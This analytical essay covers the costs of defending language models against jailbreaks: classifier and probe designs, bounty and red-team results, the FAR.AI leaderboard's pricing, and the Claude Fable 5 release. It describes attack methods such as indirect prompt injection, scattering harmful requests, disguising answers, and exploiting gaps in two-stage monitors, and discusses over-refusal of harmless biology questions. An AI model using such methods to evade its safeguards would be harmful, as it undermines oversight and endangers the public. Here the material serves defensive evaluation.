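Anthropic first used the classifiers on a commercial model when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the added computing "moderate" and gives no figure. The company also opened a standing bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. It calculated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours to win the top prize would earn $520 an hour.

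The safeguards report also records how long one repair took. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the prototype's attackers by date, used a language model to write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on those variations. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days more. This is far quicker than retraining the main model and doesn't change the main model's behaviour. The test was fairly easy, since later attacks in the same programme probably resembled earlier ones.

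After the patch, which took an afternoon, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expects that adding more examples of harmless advanced biology would fix this, but until then the errors mostly affect biologists.

### Why the successors cost less

Further attacks on the paired classifiers exposed a weakness in judging requests and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Such attacks also made the model less competent. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a benchmark of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between these results suggests that a patient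 attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Using a single classifier to judge the answer together with the request roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks, but it cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to check every answer. Two later changes reduced the cost.

One was to screen in two stages. A cheap classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one, which decides whether to block. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms, since a false alarm leads only to a second check and the user never notices. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f of exchanges goes on to the second, then

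average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In the first two-stage system, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second (c₁ ≈ 0.33c₂), and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of that average, so making it cheaper would save the most.

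The other change did this by replacing the first stage with a probe. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds little computation. For a version of Google's Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many. With c₁ close to zero and only 5.5% of traffic going on to the second stage, average compute falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. That matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

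A probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can open with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that shared opening. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could rate the opening as harmless and react only when the harmful part arrived. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. Of the variants they compared, the one with neither measure had the highest attack success rate.

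*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, had shown that the idea was plausible in tests on prompts about biological weapons. A probe using perhaps 0.1% as much computation as the main model did about as well as a separate classifier using 2%. A classifier made by retraining only the main model's last layer used perhaps 4% and did slightly better than a separate classifier using 25%. The 0.1% and 4% figures are illustrative, because the true values depend on confidential details of the model. The study did not include direct attacks on the probes, and it warns that using two stages may create a new weakness, because an attacker who fools the lighter first stage never reaches the stronger second one.

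The final design still has that opening, since an exchange that the probe does not flag never reaches the separate classifier. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score gives 55% weight to the probe's score and 45% to the classifier's. The pair does better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic then paid for results again instead of hiring a fixed panel, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Participants spent about 1,736 hours testing the final system. In the following table, a serious jailbreak is one that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

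| System | Computing (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the first design were universal in the stricter sense that they got the model to answer all eight questions, and these took 27 hours each on average. The single classifier had one universal jailbreak, found after 100 hours. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks against either two-stage system, and the one serious jailbreak against the final system took 30 hours.

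The final system uses a small fraction of the computing its predecessors needed, but its gain in robustness is less certain. If it were as weak as the first design, 198,000 queries would turn up between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of finding no more than one. The campaigns also differed in their prizes and some of their questions. Even so, the final system at least does not seem clearly weaker than its predecessors. Attackers have kept finding ways through. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage system, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a later jailbreak led Anthropic to add a new classifier to Claude Fable 5.

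The improvement in refusals is also smaller than the headline figure. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. But when Anthropic ran an updated version of the first design on live traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe was also more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests.

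### The overhead in dollars

Sharma and colleagues based their 23.7% overhead on 1,000 real exchanges from Claude.ai. The average request, including earlier conversation and any attached documents, was 19,323 tokens long, and the average answer was 607. If the main model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the classifiers cost $0.80 per million tokens checked, the average exchange costs 6.7 cents for the main model and 1.6 cents for the classifiers. The classifiers then add about 24%, which matches the published overhead after rounding. About 97% of the classifiers' cost comes from checking the request. A probe saves so much because the main model has to process those 19,323 tokens anyway.

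By the same rough arithmetic, the prototype's classifiers, which were as large as the model they guarded, would have added about 89% overhead at $3 per million tokens checked. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

At the assumed prices, a hypothetical service with ten million such exchanges a day would spend $245 million a year on the main model.

| | Prototype | Revised version, 2025 | Two stages with probe, 2026 |
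|---|---|---|---|
| Added computing | about 89% (estimate) | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Added cost per year | $218 million | $58 million | $2.4 million |
| Requests refused per day | 4.4 million | 38,000 | 5,000 |

The redesign saves this service more than $55 million a year. The prices are what a customer might pay, so the developer's own computing cost would be lower, but the ratio between the columns would stay the same.

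Computing was the larger of the two costs in the 2025 version. Its 38,000 daily refusals come to almost 14 million a year, and each would have to cost the developer about $4 in lost business to match the $58 million computing bill. A single unanswered question is worth a few cents in sales, although a customer who leaves in frustration may be worth far more than $4. After the redesign, with 5,000 refusals a day, each would have to cost only $1.34 to match the new computing bill. A developer that wanted to cut costs further should therefore try to reduce refusals before computing.

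When classifiers add 23.7% to computing use, a developer has a strong incentive to guard only its most dangerous model, or to switch the classifiers off when computing is scarce. Cutting the overhead to 1% removes most of that incentive.

### A few subjects, or all of them

These low costs are for classifiers that cover only a few subjects. On Claude Opus 4, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and the later tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not cover fraud, harassment or most other misuse. A classifier for weapons questions would not have stopped the real case that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool in late 2025 to try to break into about thirty organisations.

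Anthropic replies that the covered subjects carry the gravest harms and that this kind of defence suits them. In its view, someone with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so a filter that makes many of those answers less useful can cause the whole project to fail. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of 50 steps that must all succeed. They assume that full help gives a 95% chance of completing a step and partial help a 50% chance. With an unguarded model, the project succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If the classifiers reduce the help to partial at 40% of steps, the average chance per step falls to 77%, and the project succeeds about twice in a million attempts (0.77⁵⁰).

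The second figure is much too optimistic to use as a forecast. It is calculated as if every failure were final, whereas a real attacker could notice a failed step, ask again and repeat it. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration only. Still, an obstacle that recurs at every step hinders a long project more than a short one. Anthropic concedes that its defence gives less protection against threats that need only a little guidance, or that follow a route it did not anticipate in its rules.

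Narrow coverage has some practical advantages. Few people have a reason to search for jailbreaks that unlock only weapons questions, while many would try to get past a filter on popular but forbidden material. Covering more subjects also leads to more refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's wider rules on weapons of mass destruction, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of harmless traffic. With rules on chemical weapons alone, they had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

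Those refusals affect a small group of users. If 1% of requests concerned biology and every wrongful refusal were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that one biology request in twenty was wrongly refused. Anthropic exempts some organisations from the classifiers after checking their identity and security practices, which helps established laboratories more than students. These checks also take staff time, which none of the published overheads include.

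On balance, the reply justifies starting with weapons, where even a small reduction in risk could be worth far more than 1% of computing, but it doesn't justify calling a model with these classifiers hard to misuse in general. Extending them to computer security would be harder because defenders and intruders ask many of the same questions, and the published refusal rates don't show how many legitimate questions would be refused there.

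Detecting misuse after the fact is a cheaper way to broaden coverage. In Zhang and colleagues' method, Claude assesses each conversation right after answering. The service still holds its computations for that conversation, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. That false-alarm rate is 20 times the refusal rate of the weapons classifiers, which would be too high for a filter that blocked answers but is workable for choosing what to investigate.

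Coverage also depends on which traffic passes through the classifiers, however accurate or cheap they are. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for 11 months Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its contractors' exchanges with its models.

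## What it costs to break a hardened model

Anthropic's bounties tested the company's own defences under its own rules. Outside testers have compared many more models and defences, and a few have estimated the cost of a successful attack. Their results range from a successful attack after ten minutes of work to no success. Much of the difference depends on whether testers reuse a fixed list of attacks or adapt each attack to the defence.

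### A public contest against 22 models

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed to make AI agents break their rules. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a company's database. Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, ran the contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 simulated jobs and 22 models from eight developers. In one job, the agent was a shopping assistant whose instructions gave the user's age as 14, and attackers had to make it buy a gun. AI judges scored the attempts, and human experts reviewed appeals.

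Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. They broke every model repeatedly, on every type of forbidden behaviour. The prizes came to $171,800, or about $2.80 per successful attack. That is cheap, but the figure excludes staff and computing costs, and many of the successes were probably variations on the same idea.

Some models held up much better than others. The most robust on Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, which attackers broke in 1,636 of 112,513 conversations, or one in 69. Attackers succeeded 5.7% of the time when they typed to an agent directly, and 27.1% of the time when they used indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a log file. Training a model only to refuse bad requests from users does little to prevent indirect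 attacks.

The organisers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attempts they produced close to 100% in most models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and copying an attack costs almost nothing once someone has paid to find it.

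More capable models were not reliably safer. The institute found that models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097), so developers apparently have to spend separately on robustness. However, the contest counted a leaked medical record and a forbidden purchase alike, so its results are a better guide to how well agents follow company policy than to how well models resist attacks on the few subjects, such as biological weapons, that developers defend most heavily.

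### Published defences against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops nearly all old attacks can still fail against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attackers repeatedly proposed an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

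| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Puts a separate filter around the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
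| Runs a check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every trial |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The failure of the trained defences fits Howe and colleagues' finding that models hardened against a string in one position could still fall to the same kind of string in another. MELON's results also give a rough estimate of the value of secrecy, since attacks succeeded 19 percentage points less often when its design was kept hidden.

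On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is biased towards the humans, since hundreds of people had a chance at each case, but it suggests that a developer can't yet replace all its human testers with automated search.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out the cost of an attack. They assumed an attacker with ample computing, and they don't regard a defence as secure if a day on a cluster of chips can overcome it. That is the usual standard in computer security. But many attackers would give up before spending a day on a cluster, which matters to someone deciding what a defence is worth. The researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. Their own attackers also had the advantage of seeing each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service doesn't need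 to reveal.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must work across a range of malicious requests and produce answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, but the institute publishes no percentage threshold. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts needed ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI apparently paid GPT-4's testers, the experts' time would cost $17 for the earlier model and about $700 for the later one.

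The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by then. It credits the improvement to developers' spending on finding and fixing jailbreaks and on extra safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers and a training method at OpenAI.

Progress was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's red team, describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A developer can therefore report a large gain in robustness that applies only to the subject it worked to defend. Among the latest models from different developers, the time needed to break a model on a single subject ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

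Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The ten minutes, for instance, don't include the work of discovering the attack, which the testers already knew from public sources. Davies also reports that the testers devise more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders make progress, so a model that takes as long to break as its predecessor may be harder to break.

The latest figures concern computer security. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. GPT-5.6 followed in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. As they worked, its testers could read the safety monitor's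 reasoning, the exact policy wording and the classifiers' verdicts, none of which a real attacker would see. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks before release, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. The institute does not appear to have published a newer comparison of expert hours across models.

OpenAI's side of that contest was far more expensive. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. Four outside firms also attacked the safeguards for more than a month. The best jailbreak from the automated search barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. By contrast, the attacks on Claude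 Opus 4 that disguised its answers cut its accuracy by a third or more. With OpenAI's blocking on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0% at first and zero after repairs.

That zero applies to one attack, and the institute's experts kept finding others. The million dollars may still have bought more protection than "within hours" implies, because an outsider who can't see the monitor's reasoning would need longer, though nobody has published how much longer.

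### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the cost of jailbreaks in dollars. The team, mostly from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in June and July 2026. They assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are ways of framing a request, 21 are additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 convert the text into another form, and six are follow-up messages. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

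FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the motive, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one subject.

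Trying every combination on every request and all four models would take 1,500 × 360 × 4 = 2.16 million attempts. At an assumed 10 cents each, that is $216,000. The testers used a staged funnel instead:

1. They tried every combination on eight requests per subject and kept it for that subject if at least four attempts succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again required half to succeed.
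3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and required 54 successes.

The first stage takes 1,500 × 40 × 4 = 240,000 attempts, a ninth of the full number, and few combinations pass it against a well-defended model. Stopping early rarely discards an effective combination, since one that succeeds 75% of the time has less than a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
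|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

Experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the list to either model. Yet on these two models, expert and random attacks did best on nearly the same subjects (a rank correlation of 0.93). A developer could therefore use random search to find weak subjects before paying an expert to examine them.

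When the testers asked up to ten times without using a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave harmful answers to 15 of the 180 technical requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

### Where the prices come from

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing FAR.AI's spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that the search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker, however, needs only one jailbreak and has to check that it is reliable.

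In an appendix, Timm and colleagues model such an attacker. The attacker takes combinations in random order, makes eight attempts with each, and drops any that succeed fewer than four times. The attacker gives the rest a longer test of 103 attempts, including the first eight, and stops at the first combination that passes. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the smallest number of attempts for which a combination with a true success rate of 75% has at most a 5% chance of being accepted and one with a rate of 85% has at least an 80% chance.

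The expected price in one subject is

price = c × (8 + 95s) × (N / W) × R

- c is the average price of one attempt.
- s is the share of combinations that pass the first eight attempts, so 8 + 95s is the average number of attempts per combination.
- N is the number of combinations in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker works through N / W of them on average.
- R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the working combinations have nothing in common and grows as they share more techniques.

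Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of 1,000 combinations pass the short first test, 20 pass both tests and R is 2. The average combination then takes 12.75 attempts and costs about $1.28. The attacker works through 50 combinations for $64, and the correction doubles this to about $128. Without the short test, every combination would take 103 attempts and the search would cost $1,030 after the correction.

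The correction R is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from this pool will find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. Similarity between jailbreaks matters more once the developer starts patching, since one patch might stop all ten near-copies but only one of the unrelated jailbreaks.

With these assumptions, the prices are:

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
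|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | none found | none found |

The estimated cost depends a lot on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, using the simple average, while the model of a single attacker gives $206. The technical paper doesn't support the statement's claim that $58 is enough for an attack that works in every subject tested. The paper counts jailbreaks that work in at least one subject, and it reports none for Grok 4.5 in biology. The ranking is more dependable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest.

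### The bound for models that did not break

If every combination tested fails, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues replace W with about 3, following the statistical rule of three. If a fraction r of combinations worked, the chance that N random draws would all fail is about e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN = −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 combinations work. If so, an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average.

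The published bound is $14,200 in every subject. With a pool of 1,000, that comes to about $43 per combination, or 41 cents for each of 103 attempts. The paper gives the same bound whether or not attackers start with the short test, but by its own formula, the figure seems to fit only those who don't. If nothing works, the short test rules out almost every combination after eight attempts, so the bound should be about one-thirteenth as high, or roughly $1,100. Where jailbreaks are rare, the short test does produce a similar saving, reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's price in cyber from $6,200 to $581.

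Using the lower bound would narrow the price gap without changing the ranking. FAR.AI's claim that prices differ by more than a hundredfold compares the simple average for Grok 4.5 with the bound for the models that withstood attack. With the single-attacker prices for Grok 4.5 and a bound of $1,100, the hardened models would cost at least 5 to 11 times as much to break. They could cost far more, since the bound is only a minimum.

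The bound also describes an average, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, about one attacker in ten would find a working one within the first 35. The expert list's results are probably stronger evidence of hardening than the bound, because the same 500 combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two other models and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

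### What the automatic grader missed

All these counts depend on an automated grader. FAR.AI used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to score each answer on how fully it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the answer passed all three checks. To test the grader, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked those where they disagreed with it. The grader had wrongly passed 8 of 354 failed attacks (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 successful ones (23.6%).

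If p is a combination's true success rate, its measured rate is on average

0.764p + 0.023(1 − p)

Because of the grader's errors, a combination that works 75% of the time would score about 58% and fail the final stage. To score 75%, it would have to work about 98% of the time. Wrongly passed answers do little to offset this, since a combination that never worked would get credit for fewer than two of the 72 requests, and it needs 54 to pass. The errors therefore make universal jailbreaks look rarer, and so more expensive, than they are.

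The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes. Even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average and would usually be marked a failure. The lack of biology jailbreaks may therefore be partly due to the grader's errors as well as the safeguards.

These calculations probably overstate the effect. For the two weaker models, FAR.AI chose equal numbers of answers that the grader had passed and failed. A strong jailbreak produces more answers that pass, so the grader may miss a smaller share of its successes. For the hardened models, the miss rate is unknown, because a sample of 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no true successes. The testers also did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct. If some were wrong, there would be fewer useful jailbreaks than the counts show, and each would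 cost more.

### Repairs in one subject

FAR.AI also tested Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. The expert's list produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall. The grader's weakness in biology probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the same grader found the ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3.

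A filter on biology requests may explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI sent all the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many each service blocked before the model began to answer. Grok 4.5's service blocked more than 80% of the requests in biology, 39% in chemistry and below 10% in the other subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro's service blocked nearly all the biology requests and almost none of the rest, while Claude Fable 5's service blocked every request in every subject. Random search found no universal jailbreak in any subject where a service blocked at least 80% of the requests sent without a jailbreak.

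A service can get that result without early blocking. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked hardly any chemistry requests at that stage, yet the testers found no chemistry jailbreak, so the model's own refusals or the checks on its answers must have stopped the attacks. FAR.AI did not publish blocking rates for Grok 4.3, so it is uncertain what changed between the two versions. Still, the comparison suggests that fixing safeguards for one subject does little for the others, and that a developer should budget for each subject separately.

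The public also gains less from the best defences when other models are easier to break. Someone refused by Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI estimates that a chemistry jailbreak costs about $102. The hardened model's safeguards still matter if it is much more capable than the alternatives. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others more time to prepare.

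### Fixed attacks, and a minimum standard

FAR.AI fixed its combinations in advance. It left out methods that revise an attack based on the model's responses, because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Those methods were the ones that broke defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any subject, but the UK institute's experts had found one for cyber requests in six hours. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $600, a small fraction of the $14,200 bound. The safeguards may have changed between the two tests, but the institute also kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 until its release, only days before FAR.AI tested that model.

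*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models stopped nearly all the attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's answers. Before FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in July, Amazon had found a narrower jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

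An adaptive attack can also be cheap to automate. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described a method that found universal jailbreaks for two commercial defences. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the method needed about 660,000 queries and $330 to raise the average score on a set of harmful questions from zero to 25.5%, and further prompting raised it to 68%. Against GPT-5's input classifier, it needed about 800,000 queries and $210 to reach 75.6%. These costs are far below FAR.AI's bound, although the scores are not comparable with its 75% threshold. The costs presumably leave out the researchers' time, and a real attacker would also have to send hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries without losing the account.

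FAR.AI's prices similarly leave out the work of building the attacker's toolkit, which they assume already exists, and the risk of suspension. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents the dollar figures as a measure of the attacker's search effort and "not a price anyone would pay on a market". A seller could charge much more for a jailbreak that nobody else had, but the price falls to nothing once someone posts it online.

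Because of these limits, FAR.AI uses its tests to define only a minimum level of security, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of the 67 techniques, alone or combined, can reliably get harmful help in the five subjects. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails is open to attacks that other developers already know how to stop. FAR.AI recommends that developers meet the standard by monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering requests and answers independently, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks.

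Timm and colleagues describe these as low-cost measures, which may be true for a developer copying published designs. But they attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A competitor can save on research by copying the design, but still has to train the classifiers for its own model, reduce false alarms and repeat the tests after each change.

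FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models appeared, but it does not seem to have announced new results since July. The ranking therefore predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the gain to new training of the model itself. If the 59% also reflects only GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals, that model relied heavily on the classifiers around it when FAR.AI failed to break it.

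## One release from testing to patch: Claude Fable 5

The release of Claude Fable 5 shows more about what it costs to build and repair a model's defences than the price of a jailbreak, which reflects those defences at one moment. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, withdrew it three days later and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, mainly organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building rival frontier models. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's apps pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic said in its launch post that it needed strong enough safeguards before it could offer this level of ability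 to the public, so the cost of the safeguards has to be weighed against the sales they made possible.

### The tests before release

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It did not say how many people it moved. At an assumed $500,000 a year per person, every ten people moved would cost about $420,000 for the month, not counting the work they left undone.

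Most attackers worked from a common set of tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company chose tasks its older models could usually complete, so a failed attack would mean that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill. Many outsiders attacked Opus 4.8 behind very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

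| Tester | Target | Time | What the attacks achieved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5, final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days; unfinished at release | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks | Unknown |
| Public bounty with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks | Inferable: $18,000 to $100,000 |
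| Private bounty with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, hours unknown | Nothing | Unknown |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | At least ten days | A working attack on one Firefox flaw, and some simpler tasks | Inferable: $8,000 per tester |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Nothing | Inferable: $2,000 |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8, similar safeguards | Unknown | No completed task, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests | Unknown |
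| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, final safeguards | Unknown; 30 public jailbreaks tried | Nothing | Unknown |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of short tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards | Unknown |

The inferred costs again assume $100 an hour for testers. The lower bounty figure uses $18 an hour, the average payout in Anthropic's 2025 exercises. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on June 12, puts all the red-teaming of these safeguards, including by the US government, at "thousands of hours". Even 10,000 hours would cost only $1 million at $100 an hour.

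The bounty's 100,000 attempts are weaker evidence than they may appear, because participants had no programming access to the model and so could not run highly automated attacks, and because the public contest used a stand-in. The UK institute combined manual and automated methods against the real safeguards and seems to have come closer to a general jailbreak in about two days. It had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, and it warned against using the time taken to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models. Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to be perfect, but it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

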